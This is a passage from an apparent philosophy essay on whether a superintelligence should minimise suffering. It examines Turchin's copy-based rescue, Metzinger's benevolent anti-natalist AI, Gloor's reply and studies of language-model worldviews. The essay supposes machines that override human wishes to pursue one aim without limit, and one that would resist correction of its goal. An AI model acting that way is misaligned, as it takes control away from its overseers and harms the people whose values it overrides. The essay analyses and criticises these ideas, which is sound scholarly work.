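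Nobody could ever check whether the method had worked, because a superintelligence that produced the right farmer couldn't tell him apart from the plausible farmers who never lived on our Earth. On the copy view this doesn't matter, as long as one of the successors has the right memories. But it is a strange way to help this particular man, because the superintelligence does the same thing whether or not he existed.

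### One in 1,024 or one in eleven

Making 1,000 lives for each moment of pain would take a lot of resources, so Turchin suggests ways to reduce the number. The machine could ignore bearable pain. If people can endure agony for, say, two seconds, it could also make rescues every two seconds instead of every tenth of a second, which would cut the rescues for an hour of agony from 36,000 to 1,800. The largest reduction comes from making only one relieved copy each time instead of 1,000. Ann then has an even chance of escaping at every step. After ten steps, her chance of still being in the original timeline is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

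But suppose the machine copies only the Ann who is still in pain. After ten steps there are ten rescued Anns and one who is still suffering. If each of these eleven has an equal claim to be her, her chance of still being in pain is 1 in 11.

| Steps | Rescued copies | Chance of still being in pain if each step halves it | Chance if all continuations count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
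| 2 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |

Both columns describe the same eleven people. The halving rule gives half the total weight to the Ann who left at the first step, and 1/1,024 each to the Ann who left at the tenth step and the one still in pain. Equal counting gives all eleven the same weight, regardless of when they left. The two rules would agree if the machine also copied every rescued Ann at every step, but it would then have to run 1,023 rescued minds instead of ten, which cancels the saving.

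Turchin discusses a similar pair of cases in a later essay with James Miller. If someone makes ten copies of him at once, he has a 1 in 10 chance of being any given copy. If someone instead makes each copy from the previous one, his chance of being the last is only 1 in 1,024. He thinks the answer depends on whether a copy's history matters to identity or only its current state does, and he finds that both options lead to strange probabilities.

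His rescue seems to need both. The relieved copies count as Ann because they are in the right state, whatever caused them, which suggests counting them equally, but the figure of 1 in 1,024 depends on the path. He could reply that memory supplies the path, since the Ann who left at the third step remembers three moments of agony and the one who left at the tenth remembers ten. A comment on *The I-Less Eye*, a post about pressing a cloning button repeatedly, shows a problem with this reply. After the second press, a new agent remembers the first press but didn't exist when it happened, so its memory describes a path it never took.

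With 1,000 copies at each step, the choice of rule matters much less in practice. Equal counting gives Ann a 1 in 10,001 chance of being in the original timeline after ten steps, and the path rule gives her about 1 in 10³⁰. A cautious benevolent machine could therefore make that many copies. Under either rule, though, an Ann in the original timeline is certain to be in pain at the tenth step.

### Winning the lottery by copying yourself

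Turchin acknowledges that his plan needs what he calls "anthropic magic", and he refers to a puzzle that shows it more clearly. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a person who is a computer program and has bought a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. The program pauses itself before the draw. If it loses, it wakes up. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of it, lets them enjoy the news for ten seconds, and merges them back into one.

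If more copies mean more experience, the winning outcome carries a trillion times its normal weight during those ten seconds. A trillion times one in a billion is 1,000, so the program should expect to wake up a winner, with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor. Ann has the same odds of waking up without pain. Yet the copying happened only after the draw, and nobody else would see the program win more often than other players.

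Yudkowsky is unhappy with every way out of the puzzle. The table applies each one to Ann's rescue as well.

| Response | The lottery | Ann's rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Copying really does steer experience | The program can make itself win | Ann should expect relief |
| The odds change back after the merger | Expect to have won after 5 seconds, and to have lost after 15 | Merging the 1,000 relieved copies into one cuts her chance of relief to a half |
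| Nobody has a personal future | There is no fact about what the program will see next | Nobody leaves the pain, though other, happier moments exist |
| Identical copies add no experience | A trillion winners count as one | Identical relieved copies count as one, so her chance is a half |
| Copying divides experience without adding to it, as quantum branching seems to | The program almost certainly loses | Minds built elsewhere may take no share from the Ann in pain |

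Bostrom suggested the second response to Yudkowsky. Its drawback is that probabilities no longer combine in the usual way. The program expects to have won after five seconds and knows that a winner at that point will still be a winner ten seconds later, but it expects to have lost by then. The response would also be a problem for Turchin's sixth step, where the machine merges rescued lives to save computing power, because merging them could undo part of the rescue.

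The fourth response has a loophole. The computer could show each copy a slightly different scene, so that they were no longer identical, then make them all forget the difference before merging them. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that this response solves much. The fifth describes the only kind of splitting we have experienced, but he can't see what rule of that kind would govern copies on ordinary computers.

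Turchin has to accept the first response. He may be right, but that would mean copying computers can do very surprising things, and someone who finds the lottery trick absurd has the same reason to doubt the rescue. In the paper, he imagines that a sufferer unsure about the philosophy might still give the plan a 10% to 50% chance of working, and adds that many cancer treatments have a lower chance. He gives no calculation for these figures. The plan needs the copy view, the right way of counting, enough benevolent machines and, for most of the dead, a huge supply of other universes. Four independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, would have about a 6% chance of all being true.

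Others have stopped asking for such probabilities. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who had been thinking about copying since 1997, asked whether someone facing torture in an hour should make as many copies of themselves as possible who won't be tortured. Twelve years after the post, the commenter reported little progress and had concluded that agents who can copy and merge themselves shouldn't base decisions on what they expect to experience. A commenter on *On the Anthropic Trilemma* goes further, saying that such reasoning has no constraints unless it is tied to a decision.

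Ann has no decision to make, because she usually won't know that the plan exists and could do nothing about it if she did. The superintelligence can make its decision by comparing the worlds that would result.

### Ten moments of agony

Suppose Ann's agony lasts for ten moments, and the machine would make 1,000 copies for each. A moment of agony is worth −100, and the first moment of relief is worth +5. The machine could instead create 10,000 happy moments, each worth +10, for people unconnected to Ann. The table leaves out whatever happens later in anyone's life.

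| What the machine does | Moments of agony | Pleasant moments | Total suffering | Happiness minus suffering | Average per moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −100 |
| The 2018 rescue | 10,010 | 10,000 | 1,001,000 | −951,000 | −47.5 |
| The revised rescue | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | +49,000 | +4.9 |
| Unrelated happy people | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | +99,000 | +9.9 |

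On the suffering-only view, the 2018 rescue is a catastrophe and the revised one at best achieves nothing. The revised rescue leaves Ann's ten moments of agony in place, and since the relieved copies contain no suffering in this example, the result is exactly as good as doing nothing. But Turchin wants the pain to fade gradually. If each relieved moment still contained a thousandth of the original pain, 10,000 of them would add as much suffering as Ann's whole ordeal, doubling the total. Any headache in the long lives that follow would add more. A superintelligence whose only goal was to minimize suffering would therefore refuse to carry out Turchin's plan.

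Under classical utilitarianism, the revised rescue is good because it creates a lot of happiness, but creating the unrelated people would be better. A commenter on the 2018 post made this objection, calling the whole procedure "an algorithmic trick without ethical value". Good experiences can outweigh Ann's agony in the total, but it makes no difference whether they resemble hers. If the best possible life included the belief that one had just escaped from torture, the machine could create people with that belief without anyone having been tortured.

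The average view gives stranger results. It ranks even the 2018 rescue above doing nothing, because the rescue adds 10,000 pleasant moments along with 10,000 moments of agony. It also ranks the unrelated people higher. And if the rest of the world already had an average of +50, adding relieved moments at +5 would make things worse. Another commenter thought the plan came closest to making sense on an average view that also takes identity into account, so that Ann's good moments dilute only Ann's bad ones. The commenter found this theory strange, and it does imply that a torturer could improve matters by keeping the victim in agony while running enough happy copies of her.

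### Why it would have to be Ann

Turchin has three replies to the objection about unrelated people. The simplest is that relief makes people extraordinarily happy. He compares the machine to an angel who tells a cancer patient that the disease has gone. If relief were worth +20 in the table instead of +5, the revised rescue would score higher than the unrelated people at +10. But the commenter has already pointed out that a mind with false memories of agony would feel just as relieved, so the machine would still have no reason to look for Ann.

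He also hopes the plan would deter cruelty. Fewer cruel superintelligences might torture anyone if they knew that benevolent ones would take their victims away and punish simulated versions of the torturers. The commenter doubted that a general strategy could work against machines with so many possible goals. Deterrence also doesn't help people who have already suffered, and it can't prevent suffering caused by diseases such as cancer.

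Turchin's third reply is that if no thread of identity connects one moment to the next, creating *any* happy moments dilutes past suffering, because a randomly chosen observer is then less likely to be in a suffering moment. That is true if there is no such thread, but it also means that the unrelated people would do just as well, which may be more than Turchin intended to concede. He later lists as a drawback of the plan that the same resources could create many much happier people from scratch.

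His best defence is that these utilitarian totals leave out how long the pain lasts for the person who feels it, because they were never designed to track that. He accepts that the machine can't reduce the number of moments of agony, but it can follow each one immediately with relief. On this person-centred view, what matters is how things go for Ann, and ten moments of pain in a row may be much worse for her than a single moment would be for each of ten people.

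If the copy view and the halving rule are both correct, the rescue benefits Ann greatly. Even with a single copy at each step, in her first moment of agony she can expect only about one more painful moment instead of nine. Someone who thinks that we owe help to particular victims, and that making strangers happy doesn't meet that obligation, then has a good reason to prefer the rescue to creating unrelated people.

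But the machine doesn't shorten the long agony. With 1,000 copies per step, 1,000 continuations of Ann remember one moment of pain, another 1,000 remember two, and so on up to ten. These continuations are more fortunate, but one Ann still goes through all ten moments without a break. Anyone who holds a person-centred view ought to care about her too, especially if they started by objecting that other people's pleasure doesn't comfort someone in pain.

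One commenter also asked who would feel better. The plan could give sufferers hope only if they believed that someone would one day build such a machine, and there are easier ways to give people hope. Turchin doesn't rely on hope, since he accepts that most sufferers will know nothing about the plan. It therefore helps Ann only if she really is the person who wakes up without pain, so the moral case for the plan can be no stronger than the case for the copy view.

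### Sending a machine into the past

Another of Turchin's ideas would avoid these problems by stopping the pain itself. If physics allowed wormholes into the past, a future civilization might send something through one. The opening would probably be tiny and far from Earth, so he imagines a single microscopic robot that copies itself, travels here and hides in people's brains. The robots would record each mind and switch off suffering when it became unbearable. They would have to work in secret, because a visible change to history might prevent the civilization that sent them from ever existing.

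Ann's ten moments would then contain less agony, which is an improvement on every view in the table. Turchin says he once heard screams at night from a burning apartment, where barred windows had trapped a young girl. Such a robot could have spared her the pain while everyone outside heard the same screams. But he thinks small changes to history are unavoidable, so the travellers would be saving the past of a similar world instead of their own. He thinks it very likely that travellers from such a world have already saved ours. There is no evidence of this, and there could be none if the robots worked as intended, because they would leave everything observers saw and heard unchanged.

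## Could a benevolent superintelligence reach the goal by its own reasoning?

Turchin's rescue and Pearce's redesign of life both depend on people first giving a superintelligence the right goal. But a machine might also arrive at the goal of minimizing suffering by itself, after studying us and thinking harder about ethics than we can. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that does this. Its makers accept that it knows more than they do in every field, including ethics. It respects their interests and the values they gave it, so nothing has gone wrong with its programming. It then reasons roughly like this:

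1. The machine understands our minds far better than we do, and it is better at working out what our values imply.
2. It finds that sentient beings suffer, and fail to get what they want, much more often than they could ever notice themselves. Almost none of them achieves even a neutral balance.
3. Suffering isn't simply joy in reverse, because it comes with a loss of control and an urgent need for change that joy lacks.
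4. So although we value both more happiness and less suffering, reducing suffering is our higher value, without our realizing it.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. So never existing is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings.
7. We can't see this because of "existence bias", an evolved drive to keep existing at almost any cost.

The machine then decides to act benevolently. Metzinger doesn't describe what it does, but he says that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and don't want to kill anyone. He expects humanity would immediately declare war on such a machine, however good its arguments.

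He offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and gives it no probability. He claims only that it can be described without contradiction, and he grants that the finding about our lives might be false.

Metzinger also leaves open whether the machine would give suffering absolute or only relative priority. In a German version of the essay (Metzinger 2017), minimizing suffering becomes the machine's most important goal, which needn't be its only one. If almost every life contains more suffering than happiness, even a classical utilitarian could conclude that it would be better if there were no more births. The special urgency of suffering affects that conclusion only if many lives contain more happiness than suffering.

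### Making life worth living

In Metzinger's Scenario 2, the machine changes us instead of arguing for our extinction. Meditation, new drugs or brain technology might give our lives a positive balance, or even take us beyond pleasure and pain into a selfless state he calls "choiceless awareness". He adds that even if all 7.3 billion people then alive became vegan Buddhas, they would still live among countless suffering wild animals. He thinks even a superintelligence probably couldn't free those animals, though Pearce is more hopeful.

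As with Pearce's plan, a classical utilitarian machine would favor creating new people once their lives contained more happiness than suffering, but a machine that cared only about suffering would oppose it until those lives contained no suffering.

A machine that could improve our lives this much would have less reason to worry about existence bias. If people wrongly believe their lives are good, it could leave that belief alone and make their lives as good as they believe.

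### Twelve moments a week

The machine's main discovery is that people misjudge their own lives. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, describes small pilot studies that looked for signs of this among advanced philosophy students in Mainz. For a week, each student received ten text messages a day at random times. The students imagined an afterlife in which moments they chose from their present lives would replay forever in random order. Each time a message arrived, they decided whether to include the moment just before it.

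On average, the students chose 11.8 moments, almost 31% of those they judged. Totals ranged from 0 to 36. In a second study, the researchers left out the afterlife and asked only whether the students would like to relive each moment. The students said yes a little over 28% of the time.

The low scores surprised all the participants, and many began explaining them away. Some said that most of their moments were neutral, or that only the peak experiences make a life good. Another thought that writing a doctoral thesis added more value to life than pleasant feelings. Metzinger suspects these replies are confabulations. His hypothesis of "narrative self-deception" is that an animal that noticed how few of its moments it would repeat might lose the will to live and reproduce. Evolution may therefore have favored minds that escape a boring or unpleasant present by thinking about a longer and more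 hopeful life story.

Metzinger says that the students weren't a representative sample and that the data can't count as significant. Many answers are probably missing too, since ten messages a day for a week makes 70, but 11.8 is 31% of only about 38. The true share of good moments would be higher if students ignored their phones when they were enjoying themselves, and lower if they ignored them when they were miserable.

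A bigger problem is that someone can decline to relive a moment without having suffered in it. Few people would choose to spend eternity waiting for a lift, even though the wait isn't agonizing. They might also turn down a good moment that depended on surprise. Suppose that 30 of a student's 100 moments are good, 65 are neutral and 5 are mildly bad. The student would agree to relive about 30% of them, as in the first study, and still have far more happiness than suffering. It would be more informative to ask whether the student would rather have been unconscious for each moment.

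Even when researchers ask the right question, people need to answer it carefully. In *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience*, Hurlburt and Heavey (2015) argue that a study of inner experience should stick to specific moments and what the person directly experienced in them, set presuppositions aside, and let people become better at observing their experience through repeated attempts. The random messages picked out specific moments well. But asking whether a moment deserves to recur forever invites people to judge its value as well as report how it felt, and philosophy students probably already have theories about what makes a moment valuable.

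A superintelligence could collect much better data and might find mistakes in how people remember their own happiness. Suppose a man says he was happy for most of last month, but whenever someone asked him during the month, he said he felt miserable. He has probably misremembered. If millions of people made mistakes like this, and nearly always remembered being happier than they were, that would be good evidence for Metzinger's hypothesis.

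But suppose the man says instead that his life is worth living because he is raising a daughter and finishing a book. The same reports wouldn't show that he was wrong, because he may know how he felt and think that other things matter more. Gloor similarly argues, in his reply to Metzinger, that counting only suffering and happiness leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning. So even if the machine proved that we misjudge our feelings, it would have to assume that only feelings matter to conclude that we also misjudge our lives.

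### Is the wish to live a bias?

Metzinger calls existence bias our deepest cognitive bias. He thinks that when people are uncertain, they nearly always act to keep themselves alive, even when this is irrational. He distinguishes existence bias from ordinary status quo bias because it protects life itself, and he connects it with what the Buddha called the craving for existence.

Evolution has surely given us a strong drive to survive, but that doesn't discredit the drive, just as it doesn't discredit our fear of cliffs. If the machine treats every reason people give for being glad to exist as a product of the bias, nothing they say could count against its view. Its opponents could likewise say that its builders were depressed, or that it overrates suffering because people write so vividly about pain, and then neither side would have to consider the other's reasons.

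The machine also applies the charge selectively, because it treats the urgency of suffering as a clue to our highest value even though evolution gave us that urgency too. Metzinger could answer that urgency is part of what suffering feels like, whereas the wish to live depends on a judgment about the future, which can be mistaken. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that reducing suffering is the higher value. A cook will put out a stove fire before finishing dinner, but this doesn't mean she values putting out fires more than eating.

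The charge would be more convincing if it led to predictions that could fail. If people wanted to live just as much whatever their lives felt like, their wish would be a poor guide to whether those lives were good. But some people in unbearable pain choose to die, so the wish does depend on feelings at the extreme. The machine could measure how closely the wish to live tracks how people feel in less extreme cases.

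It could also consider how people judge lives other than their own. In the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, people thought on average that adding an extremely happy stranger made a world better, though this would not prolong their own lives. Metzinger could say that existence bias also explains this judgment, since it makes us protect life in general. But the more judgments the bias can explain, the harder it is to find one that would count as evidence against it.

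He also thinks that a fully rational superintelligence would have no such bias and would end its own existence if it saw good reasons to. It might rarely see such reasons, though. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the view that continuing to exist helps an agent achieve almost any goal. A machine that wanted to minimize suffering would therefore usually want to survive, if only to stop life from evolving again on an empty planet. This wouldn't be a bias, because the machine would still shut itself down if that reduced suffering.

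It is harder to say whether a machine would have absorbed our bias. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI doesn't value survival because, unlike living things, it has no drive to maintain itself. But the paper also argues that language models learn people's implicit values. If they do, they have presumably learned our attachment to life too, and a superintelligence built the same way might not be the unbiased judge that Metzinger imagines.

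### Who decides how the machine does ethics?

Gloor (2017), in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, is sympathetic to much of this. He thinks there are many reasons to consider reducing suffering more important than creating happiness, and that the idea of existence bias has substantial merit. But he objects that Metzinger hasn't specified how the machine learned ethics, which determines what it concludes.

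Gloor strongly suspects that there is no uniquely correct way to teach a superintelligence "ethics" or "altruism". People use such words loosely and in different senses, so the builders would have to make the meaning precise. Even if the machine learned from examples, someone would have to choose and label them. The builders would also have to decide whether the machine should follow what people actually choose or what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent.

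A man might not want to relive two-thirds of his moments and still be glad to be alive. Three machines could have exactly the same facts about him and reach different conclusions.

| How the machine works out his values | What it makes of his wish to live | Its verdict on his life |
|---|---|---|
| From what he chooses | It shows what he values | Worth living |
| From what he would want on reflection, trusting his reports about single moments | It is a bias to correct | Not worth living |
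| From what he would want on reflection, trusting his view of his life as a whole | It is his considered judgment | Worth living |

Gloor points out that a machine that learns only from people's choices could never conclude that they suffer from existence bias. A machine that works out what people would want on reflection could reach that conclusion, but only if its builders had told it, directly or indirectly, how to settle conflicts within a person's mind. Metzinger's machine tries to make our moral intuitions consistent with each other, and there are many ways to do that.

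Gloor thinks people might accept the machine's conclusion if it could persuade them through honest argument alone. In Metzinger's scenario, it can't persuade most of them, so they have to decide whether to trust the way they set the machine up or their own conviction that the outcome is unacceptable. They could rule out that outcome in advance by telling the machine never to treat a preference for continued life as a bias. This would protect them from a clever but mistaken argument, but it would also stop them from learning that they were wrong, as people have often been about ethics. Gloor says people would have to make this choice before the machine could start, but doesn't say which option is right.

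### What today's language models answer

Existing language models show how much the setup can matter, though none of them is a superintelligence. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), eight models from six companies answered two questionnaires, ten times each. The first has 18 statements about the world, such as that it is a dangerous place. On average, the models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 people did.

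The second questionnaire has 42 multiple-choice questions. In one, the models had to consider suffering and joy, failure and achievement, and loss and love, and say whether human life is something to affirm and celebrate or something to endure. All eight chose to affirm it. They take a darker view of the world than people do, but they don't reach the same conclusion as Metzinger's machine.

This is weak evidence about how the models weigh suffering. The question had only two answers, concerned only human life, and mixed suffering with failure and loss. A model that gave suffering ten times the weight of happiness could still have picked the optimistic answer if it rated life's joy or meaning highly enough. Since the models were trained on human writing, their agreement with us can't show that we are free of existence bias.

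The study gives better support to Gloor's point about setup. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When the two versions rated how good, safe and alive the world is, the raw model's ratings fell within the human range and the assistant's fell below it. The researchers tested only one such pair and couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible. Even the short instruction "You are a tax accountant" shifted the models' answers towards putting human needs ahead of the interests of other living things. A superintelligence whose priorities shifted in the same way would leave most of the world's suffering out of its calculations.

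Instructions also affected models' ethics in a test called Philosophy Bench. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, the ethics of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted more than any other model's when it was told to focus on either rules or consequences.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models agree with two parts of utilitarianism. Most models strongly endorsed caring about everyone impartially but strongly rejected harming some people to help others. This combination matches neither the general public's views nor any particular moral theory. A superintelligence with these views would refuse to kill people to end suffering, but it might still try to persuade them not to have children.

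### If there were a moral truth to find

Gloor's objection is strongest if there are no moral facts for the machine to discover. Metzinger agrees that there are none. He says that a sentence like "one should minimize suffering" is neither true nor false, and that his machine only tries to find out what is in our own best interest, given our values. But if nearly everyone has heard the machine's arguments and still rejects its conclusion, it is hard to see why that conclusion would describe their values better than they do themselves.

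Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, Metzinger's machine could discover that nobody should have children, and everyone who disagreed would be mistaken, as people can be about a theorem. People can check a theorem's proof, and they could check the machine's description of how they feel. But it is much less clear how they could check its claim about how much their feelings matter.

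Häggström points out that moral realism would make a superintelligence behave morally only if an intelligent enough agent could learn the moral truth and knowing it would compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute moral realism and both of these further conditions. Häggström calls the combination of all three the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though he gives it a probability above zero.

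Without it, a machine has a strong reason to keep the goal it started with. Häggström's example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It judges the change by which option will lead to more paperclips, so it nearly always decides to keep its goal. He allows for special cases. For example, a more powerful machine might promise it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it changes its goal and threaten to destroy it otherwise. It would then agree to protect ecosystems, but only because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

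A classical utilitarian machine would reason in the same way. Even if it understood every argument for the suffering-only view, it would still check whether adopting that view would produce more happiness minus suffering, and would normally find that it wouldn't. Metzinger's machine can reach its conclusion only because it started with the more open-ended goal of working out what we value and acting on it. Its builders chose that goal and how the machine should pursue it.

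Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a middle possibility, in which machines that reflect on their goals might end up with one of several stable goals, depending on where they start. Designers would then have less freedom than if a machine could keep any goal, but their choices would still decide which stable goal it reached.

If the Tall Order is true, designers can't be sure the result will be good for us. Häggström notes that even philosophers who expect a superintelligence to reason about ethics admit the moral truth might require human extinction. If the suffering-only view were that truth, any intelligent enough machine would come to prefer an empty world, whatever goal its designers had given it. If the view were true but knowing it didn't compel anyone to act, the designers could still choose another goal, and would have to decide between what was right and what was best for humanity.

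Whether Metzinger's machine would accept correction depends on what happened to its original goal after it reached its conclusion. If it still aimed to act on our values and thought that minimizing suffering was the best way to do so, it would have reason to accept correction if it had mistaken neutral moments for bad ones. But if minimizing suffering had replaced that goal, the machine would judge any correction by whether it led to less suffering. It would then have a reason to stop us from restoring the original goal, even if it had adopted the new one by mistake.

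## What can go wrong when one aim overrides all others?

A machine with the goal of minimizing suffering will use all its abilities and resources to pursue it, whether its designers chose that goal or the machine reached it by its own reasoning. The result could be terrible even if suffering deserves great weight.

### An aim with no stopping point

An ambulance may drive through a red light, but traffic rules still matter. People put other values aside in an emergency because they expect to return to them once it is over.

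A machine whose only aim is to relieve all suffering would never be finished. Suppose it has cut the chance of pain ever returning to one in a billion, and could use the energy of another star to cut it to one in ten billion. Under the formula −*S*, it has no reason to keep the star for anything else. It would preserve freedom, knowledge, love and justice only where they helped reduce suffering. It might continue medical research but abandon the study of music history. It would keep friendship as a remedy for loneliness until it found one that used fewer resources, and it would convict an innocent person if the verdict calmed enough people down.

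Turchin admits that his own project might take almost all the resources of the observable universe, because the benevolent superintelligences would have to outnumber the cruel ones. He concedes that the benevolent side might still lose, because a cruel machine could use its entire universe to torture one randomly chosen person. Using so much matter would also prevent alien civilizations from arising. Turchin counts this as a risk, but a machine that cared only about preventing suffering would count it as a benefit, because those aliens would never suffer.

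A goal of maximizing happiness has the same problem. A machine with that goal would fill every galaxy with whatever minds got the most pleasure out of each unit of energy, and would preserve love or knowledge only if they were efficient sources of pleasure. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, already has this structure. The system is trained to get as much reward as it can, just as a simple kind of utilitarian tries to create as much pleasure as possible, and no amount is enough for either.

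Giving suffering a large but finite weight avoids much of the problem. If one unit of suffering counts as much as 100 units of happiness, the machine will stop when removing the next unit of suffering would destroy more than 100 units of happiness. The objection therefore applies to making the relief of suffering the sole priority or giving it lexical priority. Even then, it would not persuade a tranquilist, who thinks the lost joys had no value.

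### One chance in a trillion

Suppose a machine could give ten billion people an extra thousand years of splendid life each, or ten trillion happy years in total. The project also has a one in a trillion chance of leading to one person's torture. If that torture would be 1,000 units past the line, the project raises the expected amount of suffering past the line by a billionth of a unit. On the threshold view, happiness counts only when two options tie on that amount, so the machine has to refuse.

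The threshold view ranked World A above the empty world only because nobody in World A suffered past the threshold, but a machine could never be certain that this would remain true of living people. Once the machine compares expected amounts of such suffering, World A ranks below the empty world. The threshold view then protects happy worlds no better than the suffering-only view does.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every view that gives one consideration lexical priority must choose among three ways of handling such chances.

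| Rule | What it implies for the happy years | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any chance of torture has absolute priority | The machine refuses | Almost every act carries some chance of torture, so happiness hardly ever matters |
| Only certain torture has absolute priority | The machine accepts, and might accept even with a 99% chance of torture | Almost nothing is certain, so the priority hardly ever applies |
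| Chances above a cut-off have absolute priority | The machine accepts if the cut-off is higher than one in a trillion | Several acceptable acts can add up to an unacceptable one |

One compromise is to let the machine ignore risks below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and two projects each carry a risk just below that. The machine may carry out either project, whether or not it carries out the other, yet it may not do both, because together they carry a risk of nearly two in a million. Huemer finds this paradoxical. A superintelligence would face this problem constantly, because it might make an enormous number of decisions. After a trillion decisions, each with an independent one in a trillion chance of causing torture, there is a 63% chance that at least one has done so.

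The machine could keep a running total of the risks it has taken and stop when the total reaches the cut-off. Huemer replies that the same rule would force criminal courts to close. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the cut-off, millions of trials would almost certainly push the total risk of punishing someone innocent far above it.

Limiting the risk to each individual works no better. Huemer imagines a soldier who has two ways to end a war, either of which would save many more lives than are lost. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A rule that nobody may face more than a 10% risk of being killed while innocent forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of a city.

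### Repairs and what they cost

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue that such priorities can survive within ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This works if there is a ceiling on the total value of the lesser good. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates this with headaches and a death. The first headache counts as 1, the second as ½, the third as ¼ and so on. No number of headaches adds up to 2, so if a death counts as 2, it is worse than any number of them. But because the death is only finitely bad, a one in a trillion chance of it matters less than a single headache.

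A machine could treat happiness the same way. Suppose all the happiness in the world can never be worth more than 10, and one tortured life counts as −10. If the ten trillion happy years raise the total from 0 to 9.9, they easily outweigh a one in a trillion chance of losing 10.

Smith objects that this values people's wellbeing unequally, since the thousandth person's headache hurts as much as the first but counts for almost nothing. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, adds that the right choice can depend on whether past benefits are counted. A donor can spend $1,000 either on curing ten thousand mild headaches, worth about 5 in total, or on a 1% chance of saving a life. Saving the life would be worth 10, so the chance is worth only 0.1 and the donor should cure the headaches. The donor then receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count, curing more is worth only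 about 0.001, so the donor should try to save the life. If the count starts again from zero, the donor should cure headaches again.

If the count starts again each time, a donor can do more good by paying in instalments, which is absurd. If it never starts again, the value of curing a headache could depend on how many headaches humanity has cured throughout history, which is Parfit's objection about research in Egyptology. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas find the same problem with "timid" approaches in general, which may let an agent pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under such approaches, the right choice can depend on events in remote regions of space and time that the choice doesn't affect.

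The ceiling also fails when the possible suffering is astronomical. A one in a trillion chance of 10¹⁹ tortured minds counts the same as ten million tortured lives, or −100 million on the scale above, while happiness can never total more than 10. The machine would again refuse every benefit that carried such a risk. Capping suffering too would solve this, but then the last few billion victims would count for almost nothing, which people who want to give suffering priority are unlikely to accept.

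Another repair is to ignore very small risks altogether, as Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) proposes. Smith tests the idea with an example. Suppose one of ten million painkillers is poisoned, and we ignore any risk below one in five million. We may then give a pill to a friend with a headache. If ten pills are poisoned, the risk is one in a million and we may not. But we could also treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome with a chance of one in ten million, and ignore all ten. If we list every pill separately, including the good ones, each outcome is improbable enough to ignore and we have nothing left to base the decision on.

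Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most likely one. This always leaves something to consider, but the verdict still depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need one, such as failed brakes. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile would not, so we can't ignore that risk however we divide it up, even if only one pill in ten trillion is poisoned. Smith's rule therefore brings back the original problem whenever a tiny risk works like a lottery. It might also allow a machine to ignore faults in its own design, even fairly common ones, because they would need a special explanation.

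It is also unclear why a superintelligence should ignore small probabilities. Lee-Stronach justified ignoring them partly by the limitations of real decision-makers, and accepts that more capable agents might be able to handle them. Smith replies that even an ideal agent may need to ignore some, because otherwise small risks of death would decide every choice and a friend's headache would never count.

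Huemer's own, simpler solution is to give certain torture a finite weight *W*, so that a probability *p* of torture has weight *p* × *W*. Suppose one person's torture is as bad as a billion happy years are good. A one-in-a-trillion chance of it then counts as much as a thousandth of a happy year, or almost nine hours. The machine would accept the project even though it gives torture enormous weight. The risk problem is therefore a reason for designers to reject lexical priority, but not a very high finite weight.

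A machine that maximized happiness would accept the ten trillion happy years too, but tiny probabilities could mislead it in other cases. Suppose a stranger claims he can create 10⁴⁰ happy lives, and the machine thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that this is true. The offer is then worth 10²⁰ happy lives in expectation, so the machine should give the stranger whatever he asks for, even if that means abandoning everyone on Earth. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging, and *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists it among the problems that ignoring small probabilities is supposed to solve.

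### If the universe is infinite

Suppose infinitely many minds are suffering in distant parts of the universe, as they would be if Turchin were right that everything possible exists. Total suffering is then infinite, and it stays infinite whether a superintelligence rescues a billion people or tortures another billion. A superintelligence that judged its acts only by this total would have no reason to prefer the rescue to the torture.

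Smith describes a small-scale version of this problem, in which a death counts as infinitely bad. A medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient is then no worse than one with a 1% chance, because both have infinite expected harm. He solves this by scoring lives and headaches separately, so that a death has a finite score in its own category, but that doesn't help when the number of victims is infinite.

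A better approach is to compare only what the machine can change. This excludes suffering in regions it can't reach, just as it excludes past suffering, so rescuing a billion people counts as an improvement.

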